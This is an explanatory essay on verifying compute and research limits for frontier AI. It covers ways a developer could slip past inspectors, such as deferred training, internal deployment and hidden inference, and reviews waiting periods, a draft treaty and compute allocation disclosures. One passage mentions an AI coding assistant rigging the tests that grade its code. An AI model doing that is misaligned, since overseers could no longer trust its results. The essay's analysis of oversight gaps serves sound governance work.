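A developer could get round an inspection by delaying some of the training until afterwards. The 500 training-script tasks in the coding assistant's declaration used 12% of its post-training compute, or about 7×10²⁴ FLOP. The company could leave these tasks out of the inspected run, let the inspector confirm that no environment rewards AI research, and then train on them in about two days on the same cluster.

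**Better agent software** can change what a model achieves without altering its weights. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that success rises steeply with the first few additions, such as a command line and a way to edit files, and then levels off. In support, it notes that one deliberately minimal agent reportedly solves about 74% of SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks.

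This may be because developers now train models inside agent software, rewarding them for planning, running and debugging code over many steps. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that such training replaces much of what outside software used to do. If so, better software is less likely to overturn an inspector's findings about coding than it was in 2023.

The effect may be larger on unfamiliar tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares four versions of agent software around the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The simplest version had the lowest average score, and each higher-scoring version also cost more on average. Part of the improvement may come from extra inference, although an agent that gets further in a puzzle also has more to do, which could itself raise the cost.

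Inspectors who copy published test methods may start well behind the frontier. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers on model evaluation, which found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index at the time of testing.

**More inference per task.** The simplest way to use more inference is to attempt the same task repeatedly. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. In practice the attempts won't be fully independent, and somebody has to recognise the successful one. This is often easy in AI research, because the best training script is the one that reaches the lowest loss. An inspector who allowed one attempt per task could seriously underestimate what the company would get from 20.

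*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme, hypothetical example. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a system that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The example shows why a limit on training compute doesn't determine what a model can do.

### The company is the first user

Even without these improvements, the finding about use would no longer hold if the company gave the finished model to its own researchers.

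In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them. Their main reason is that AI researchers are a laboratory's scarcest and most valuable staff, and a company that automates their work can use the extra progress to extend its lead. Internal copies of a model may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the copies customers use.

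Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about internal deployment. More has since become public, including Google DeepMind's use of agents to run experiments for the next Gemini. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI systems might design and train their successors on their own within two years.

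Automated AI research consists largely of inference. When the coding assistant is used to interpret a result, devise a better optimiser and write the code for it, its weights don't change. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, or 8×10¹¹ FLOP for a model with 400 billion weights. If each copy produced 50 tokens a second and the chips ran at 10% of their rated speed, a thousand copies would need about 400 chips, or 0.4% of the cluster that trained the model.

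The coding assistant's developer could finish an entirely commercial training run and start using the resulting model for automated research the next day, and every record the inspector had read would still be accurate. Many research experiments train small models to test an idea. They may need far more chips than the agents that designed them, but none has to be nearly as large as the inspected run.

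Most rules on compute don't address how a model is used after training. Ansari notes that the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to training and doesn't mention inference, and that the same was true of the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which has since been revoked. The coding assistant would cross the European threshold because of the compute used to train it, and using a thousand copies for AI research would add nothing to its total.

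The law may still cover internal use in other ways. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. The EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that its duties for inference remain undeveloped.

### Checking a model that is already in use

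Inspectors who stayed after the training run would need different evidence for each kind of change:

| What the developer does | Compute needed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model | Up to about 3×10²⁴ FLOP | A new hash, or answers the inspected weights wouldn't give |
| Trains it on the 500 research tasks | About 7×10²⁴ FLOP | The same signs, and the training jobs in the logs |
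| Gives it better agent software | Almost none | The software itself, and transcripts of its use |
| Allows more inference per task | Depends on the number of attempts | Token counts for each job |
| Lets its own researchers use it | None beyond the inference | Records of who ran the model and for what |

Changes to the weights are the easiest to detect. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains that verifiable inference would show an auditor whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to particular weights. Developers also have reason to want this, because it would expose an employee or intruder who had tampered with a model.

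Inspectors would need hashes of everything loaded onto the chips, not just the original model file, because LoRA fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour while leaving that file unchanged. They could also re-run a sample of the model's answers on the original weights alone, which would usually produce different tokens if the model had been fine-tuned. Neither check would detect new agent software or a larger inference budget.

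It is harder to tell how much inference serves the company's own research. Dean and Larsen propose logging the account, model, chip time and number of tokens for every inference job, along with a transcript unless the company has agreed with the user not to keep one. They count evaluations, coding agents and practice attempts for reinforcement learning as internal inference, so a large internal total wouldn't show that agents were doing AI research. Nor would a small total rule it out, because the 400 chips that could run a thousand copies would be about 0.02% of a fleet of 1.7 million.

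Inspectors would therefore have to look at individual jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests starting with those that use the most compute and checking whether they serve capabilities research. Inspectors would probably find the compute-heavy experiments before they found the agents that planned them. The article also proposes limiting how long agents may work alone and preventing them from starting training runs or authorising new deployments. Inspectors could use the logs to check whether agents had kept to those limits, without deciding what the agents were trying to achieve.

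A company could also disguise internal work as a customer's. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the company might do research through the public version of its own model and bring the results back inside, or use another company's model the same way. A contractor with an ordinary customer account could do this. If the provider had promised not to keep transcripts for that account, the inspector would have little to read.

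Inspectors could check what Dean and Larsen's logs record about outputs that feed into training by comparing hashes of those outputs with hashes of the files in the next model's training data. This would work only if nobody had edited the text in between. Ideas are harder to trace, because an engineer might read the coding assistant's proposal for a new optimiser and type the code by hand. The model would then have contributed to its successor without any of its output appearing in the training data.

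How well this would work depends on who is being inspected. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but none is rated adequate against a state that runs the models itself and is determined to cheat. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven mechanisms sampled. They suggest a government could begin checking its own companies well before rival governments could rely on the same methods.

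### Should inspectors verify inference first?

One response is to pause all training and let datacentres run only permitted, finished models. Lui notes that AI 2040, the scenario that contains the AI Futures Project's Plan A, proposes building inference-only verification first and adding verified training later.

There is a good case for that order. Inference is easier to check than training, because an inspector can re-run one answer without reconstructing months of work. A fixed list of permitted weights would also keep earlier findings about those weights current. And the rule would block many of the experiments that automated research depends on, without the inspector having to determine their purpose. A permitted model could still propose a new optimiser, but nobody could test it by training a model on the monitored chips.

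Some progress would continue under an inference-only rule. Engineers could improve the agent software and give the permitted models more inference, and agents could prepare code and ideas for when training resumed. Lifland uses the term "software overhang" for the unused progress that builds up when a rule delays training but not research, and warns that it could cause a sudden burst of improvement later, or that China could steal it in the meantime. An inference-only rule would probably leave a smaller overhang than a rule that only postponed large runs, because it would make it harder for researchers to test their ideas.

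In December 2026, Lui warned that researchers and governments may commit all or most of their technical and political effort to inference-only verification. She doesn't think that approach is useless, and she isn't calling for an all-out effort on training verification instead. But a government that wants companies to keep releasing better products, such as the coding assistant, can't adopt a rule that forbids all training. If training verification isn't ready, that government would have to choose between halting commercial development and allowing training that nobody can check.

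Plan A needs more than inference-only checks. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies would train stronger models in the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that the United States and China would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop when the models were about as capable as the most gifted humans, then use those models for around ten years, partly to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Even with the weights frozen, inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from work on a stronger successor.

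### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The period would last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. The proposal is part of "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", one of Amodei's five principles for American legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI-written code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without any human involvement, and he uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

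Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The pledge would change nothing unless the company might otherwise put a new model to work on its successor within two weeks, so it is also evidence of how laboratories normally behave. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway process might take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add at most 12 weeks.

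The actual delay per model would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do the work that takes 50 days with the new one, so they would lose only ten days. These losses add up over successive models.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the total:

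| Rule | Estimated delay | Delayed until |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |

The estimates for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland stresses that his figures are highly uncertain, and he generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. For comparison, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting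 capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They favour that policy and also work with the AI Futures Project.

A wait would also give inspectors time to test the model before it was used in research. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so a 14-day wait allows one at most. Sixty days would allow a second round with better tools and more attempts, which might reveal abilities that the first round missed.

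Verifying the wait would take most of the checks described above. Under Lifland's list, inspectors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model, distinguish internal from external use, check that nobody brings in research done through a public model, and account for all of the company's compute. This is demanding, but inspectors would mostly need to establish which weights ran where, and they wouldn't have to show that the training run was commercial.

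Depending on its details, a waiting period could still require inspectors to judge purpose. Anthropic's pledge covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so an inspector would have to judge what a given piece of research was aimed at. Evaluators also need to run the new model during the wait, and some of their tests involve having it do AI research. A script that the coding assistant speeds up for an evaluation would be just as useful in the next training run.

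The company also has some control over when the waiting period starts. If it starts at the end of training, engineers could use a checkpoint from a week earlier that is nearly as capable. They could train an older, permitted model on the new model's answers and use the older one instead. Or they could release a series of models, none of which would count as significantly more capable than the one before. The rule would have to cover late checkpoints and models trained on a restricted model's outputs, and require improvement to be measured from the last model that had completed its wait.

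A stricter version would be easier to check. During the wait, the restricted weights could run only on servers for customers and on a separate testing cluster, and the results of any tests involving AI research would stay on that cluster. Inspectors could then treat any other copy inside the company as a violation, whatever it was doing. This would also block ordinary work. For example, the company's engineers couldn't use their new coding assistant to fix the billing system until the wait ended.

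## Can prohibited research go ahead without a large training run?

Before the coding assistant's main run, its developer chose an architecture, an optimiser and a data mixture by training many much smaller models and comparing the results. A limit on large runs does not restrict that work. If the research behind a prohibited model happens mostly in small experiments, an inspector who watches only large runs could miss it.

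### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress means reaching a given ability with less training compute, through better methods or better data. The simplest way to measure its yearly rate is to pick a level of ability and track how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach it has fallen. Some researchers instead fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and release date.

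Data on how quickly training becomes more compute-efficient are poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

More careful estimates are less absurd but still vary widely. The commonly cited figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, estimates a higher rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend at each level of ability. A weighted average of those trends gives 60×, though the author's overall guess is 20×.

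| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures that agree closely, with the compute needed halving every six to eight months. But one restates the 3× estimate from 2024, one is a guess by Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is inferred from the falling price of running open models.

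How fast training becomes more efficient determines how long a compute threshold stays useful. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The coding assistant took 300 times that much compute to train. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about five years. At 10× a year it would take two and a half years, and at 20× less than two.

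Progress under such a treaty might be slower than these rates suggest, because some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's output. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If nobody could train stronger teachers, small models could learn only from existing large models.

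Governments could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks this kind of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He adds that better methods for distributed training would let a developer spread one large run over many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Authorities could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because a published method can't be taken back.

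### Where the research compute goes

Final training runs account for a small part of what laboratories spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research compute. They calculated shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

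The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI counts even a large rehearsal for the final run as an experiment in its accounting for OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations. More recent figures cover only total spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so its experiments probably cost far more now than they did in 2024.

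If the coding assistant's run used a tenth of its developer's research compute, about 1.9 billion chip-hours went to other research. Any experiment that occupied the full 100,000-chip cluster for more than seven hours would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, but a thousand smaller experiments could each stay under it.

### Does a discovery need a large run?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that scale matters. Earlier work had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared small models with and without each one. The largest change was the move from the LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language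 models use. Together, the changes they tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for data, tokenizers and one further architectural change brought the total to about 76 times.

They then trained both architectures at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI reads their results as a 6-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold one at 3×10¹⁶. Extended to the scale of 2023's models, the gains multiply to

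352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The factor of 352 comes from the move to the Transformer, the 3.7 from a better balance between model size and amount of data, and the 2.6 from everything else counted. The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply. If future progress works the same way, a ban on large runs would also slow the progress that makes the ban less effective over time.

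That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the 352 figure applies. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also tested for gains that grow with scale and reported that they were negligible. The new study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

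The evidence on the other side concerns how researchers find new methods, not how much the methods help. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original experiments used. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or on eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

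The Transformer is on this list. It is the clearest example of a gain that needs large scale, but all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took only about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could perform in 28 hours.

Barnett's figures cover only published work and leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop a new method has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and they might look for different kinds of methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning larger runs.

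Testing is harder to do with little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits DeepSeek with important new methods despite its limited compute, but notes that finding out whether a method scales often takes a lot of compute. One of the researchers who pre-trained GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that does badly in small tests might also turn out to be the best one at full scale.

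An inspector of large runs is therefore well placed to catch someone using a method whose benefits grow with scale, but not someone discovering it. A secret group with a few hundred chips could probably collect promising ideas, though it would have trouble telling which ones worked at full scale. It would not have this trouble with a method that helped small models as much as large ones.

### The argument over Plan A

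The same disagreement arose when the AI Futures Project published Plan A. The plan would make AI research public and try to get most progress from larger, monitored training runs instead of better algorithms. Companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves.

One critic objected that researchers might then find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing new methods. A reader who supported the plan replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, but their figure describes how much past methods helped at the scale of 2023, not the probability that the next important method will need a large run.

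The critic also doubted that openness would remove the incentive to make discoveries, since the Transformer and many earlier advances came from people who gave their results away. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to a stricter version if it had political support. Secrecy is also difficult because, if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories and both learned of a very efficient method, either government could use it in secret.

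Others proposed restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and one of them thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. The same author warned that dismantling chip production would make a secret project more dangerous. In a world with few chips, a hidden group with 100,000 of them could take the lead if it improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold, though it would matter little in a world full of datacentres.

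### What piles up during a delay

A rule that postpones large runs but leaves research alone would create the software overhang that Lifland warned about.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contains two simple formulas that help explain how it works. Let T be the training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capability. Researchers usually assume

C = A × T,

so that better algorithms help at any scale. In an extreme version of scale dependence,

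C = min(A, T) × T,

and algorithms better than the available compute can exploit bring no benefit until T increases.

Suppose A and T are both 10, so C is 100 under either formula. A rule then holds T at 10 while researchers raise A to 1,000. Under the usual formula, C rises to 10,000 during the delay, so the permitted runs become a hundred times more capable. Under the extreme formula, C stays at 100 and the delay seems to be working. If the rule then allows T to rise to 1,000, C rises to a million, whereas the same run would have reached only 10,000 without the stored discoveries.

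Gains that work at every scale therefore weaken a compute limit while it is in force, whereas gains that work only at large scale accumulate unused until it ends. Real methods probably fall between the two formulas. The accumulated gains would also be less reliable than the arithmetic implies, because nobody could have tested the methods in a large run.

A delay can still be useful despite an overhang, because the jump would probably bring AI back to roughly where it would have been anyway, and governments would have had the extra time. However, they would then have less time to react to each new level of capability, and a developer that broke the rule early could use the whole stockpile before anyone else. Raising the limit in small steps would spread out the jump, but wouldn't stop a developer from cheating.

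### A treaty that restricts research too

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting both training and research. Under this draft treaty, written by four MIRI staff members, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A shorter version for a 2026 conference keeps the main limits.

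| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve it first |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

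Together, the limits would make a prohibited run on an unmonitored cluster very slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, but the United States and China would have to agree to keep them lower after that. The body might need to lower them often. If algorithms improve 3- to 10-fold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would be as effective as about 4 to 20 times that amount was in August 2025, when the authors were judging which models were safe.

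Inspectors wouldn't have to establish what an oversized run was for, because unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The coding assistant's run would be 300 times over the limit, and its developer couldn't defend the run by pointing to customers.

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over all the code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. They could also ask for checkpoints, and the technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

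**Restricted research.** The draft restricts research that would:

- significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- allow training outside monitored sites
- improve AI chips or their manufacture.

A research division would classify each restricted activity as banned or controlled. Controlled activities could continue under monitoring. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work.

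American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on something close to them, and would track where these people were employed. Auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers would have protection. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. An unapproved method in a monitored run would also be a sign of restricted research.

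People could keep using existing models, and research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The technical body could approve runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considered safe, including self-driving cars, medicine and safety evaluations. Applying these exceptions would require judging purpose, which the compute limits avoid.

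### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They think leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Their argument will persuade only people who accept something like their estimate of the risk.

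They also call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that without them, algorithmic progress would force governments to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which they consider morally worse. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need so many fewer chips that the compute limits wouldn't apply to it at all.

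They cite as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Act is an awkward precedent on free speech. The Supreme Court might have ruled on the principle after a magazine tried to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case. Machine-learning methods are also taught all over the world, unlike nuclear weapons design in 1946. The authors respond to the worry that tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

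Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft treaty. The four authors expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but admit that work on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett, one of the four, adds in his later paper that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states might not open classified programmes to inspectors. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft lets each country run its own verification effort using all the treaty body's data, and as a last resort it authorises sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

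Interviews would also reveal less if AI systems did the research, because fewer people would need to know about it. Based on the earlier figures, 16 unmonitored H100s could run about 40 copies of the coding assistant, or repeat all of the original Transformer experiments in under two hours. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much through inference alone, which is partly why their draft lets people keep using them. That is much harder to say of late-2026 models, because METR has tentatively found that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

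## How well would a rule that sorts permitted from prohibited work perform?

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would not require anyone to decide what a particular training run was for. A company could spend only a fixed share of its total compute on capabilities research and would report regularly on how it used the rest. Lifland calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures, and Dean and Larsen describe how a company would produce them.

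The coding assistant's run would count as capabilities research, because Dean and Larsen include all training of more capable AI systems. It would use up part of the developer's allowance without breaking the rule. Suppose the developer has 1.7 million H100s and the cap is 15%. Over the run's 87 days, the fleet would supply about 3.5 billion chip-hours, of which 530 million could go to capabilities research. The run takes 208 million, so the company could finish its product and still have about 320 million chip-hours for experiments. An inspector could apply the rule to this run without knowing whether the company planned to sell the assistant or use it to build the next model. But the inspector would need to know what happened on the other 85% of the fleet, because the company would gain by describing research there as something else.

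### How a company would produce the figures

1. The company logs every job and its details, including the type of chip and the hours used.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. They also estimate how much compute was idle, for example in spare machines and racks not yet in service.
3. They convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100.
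4. The company publishes the share that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. It adds its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects, drawn at random from those it classed as outside capabilities research.
5. An outside auditor checks the report, and the company publishes any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

The conversion in step 3 can change the result substantially. For example, a company might have 1,000 chip-hours, 800 on older chips and 200 on newer ones that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. If it uses 150 of the newer chips' hours for research, research takes 15% of the raw hours but 375 of 1,300 units, or 29%, after conversion. No single ratio will be exactly right, since a new chip's advantage may be larger for inference than for training. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders dispute them.

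Dean and Larsen illustrate the published shares with an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
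| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These are examples, not measurements. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. That resembles the "before" column, but the filing divides money instead of chip-hours, and research and development in a company's accounts would normally include safety work. Anthropic has separately proposed that developers publish their compute allocation, and it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor the figures.

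There is no settled way to count the compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warned that nobody had resolved which activities to include. The only public guidelines its authors knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, which requires someone to decide which failed experiments belonged to which model. A company-wide report avoids that problem, because a failed experiment counts as research whichever model it was for.

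### What counts as capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else.

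Taken literally, "any" would cover nearly all research at an AI company, since even a study of how models deceive people might suggest a better training method. But Dean and Larsen also have a category for research whose effects on capabilities are "minimal", so an auditor would need to know how large a minimal effect can be.

A companion piece offers a fuller definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for it:

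- Substantially restricting the compute that companies spend on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- It should still do so if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- Reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

The simplest definition that meets all three would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety and the public can keep its access to AI models. They think this access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but suggest dropping these exemptions if auditors find them too hard to apply.

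They acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they prefer false positives to false negatives. A false positive is harmless work that auditors count as capabilities research. Suppose a company spends 15% of its compute on capabilities research, which is the most it is allowed, and 20% on safety. If auditors wrongly count a tenth of the safety work, the company's reported total is 17% and it has to cut two points. Safety projects that auditors might miscount would then compete with the next training run for the same allowance, and a company in a race would probably cut the safety projects first. Preferring false positives makes sense if the only aim is to slow AI down, but it works against the aim of freeing compute for safety.

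Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is right for calculating a company's total. The 400 chips that could run a thousand copies of the coding assistant to plan experiments are only about 0.02% of the fleet, too little to matter under any cap on total compute. It is less clear that such work contributes little to progress, because Barnett found that a quarter of the published pre-training innovations he examined had needed almost no compute. A cap would slow the testing of ideas more than the discovery of new ones.

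### Applying the definition to mixed work

Suppose the developer's safety team trains the coding assistant to stop rigging the tests that grade its code. The assistant becomes more honest and also writes more code that works. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, this training counts as capabilities research, whichever team did it. Such overlap is common. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, and the method then made chatbots much more useful.

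In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid judging such cases. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the code and results. The minimum would start at about 5% and rise to perhaps 25%. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would only need to check that it had published the work. But companies wouldn't want to use their best unpublished methods in these projects, so they might learn less about their real systems. The group would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold some details.

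Publication wouldn't stop safety research from improving capabilities. The group modelled a rule under which 70% of compute served customers, 25% went to published safety research and 5% to capabilities research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, which would double the effective amount of capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares several such rules in an economic model and finds that a company loses little by committing to fixed shares in advance, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

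Product work is similarly hard to classify. If a bank pays the developer to adapt the coding assistant to its payment software, the work looks like narrow product development, but it could also improve the assistant more broadly. Practice on ordinary technical tasks made Mehta and colleagues' model better at much longer jobs. An auditor therefore can't rely on the name of the product. An auditor would learn more by testing the model on tasks unrelated to the product, before and after the training, and counting the training as capabilities research if those scores rose noticeably. The bank's project would then count as capabilities research only if it had made the assistant better at other things.

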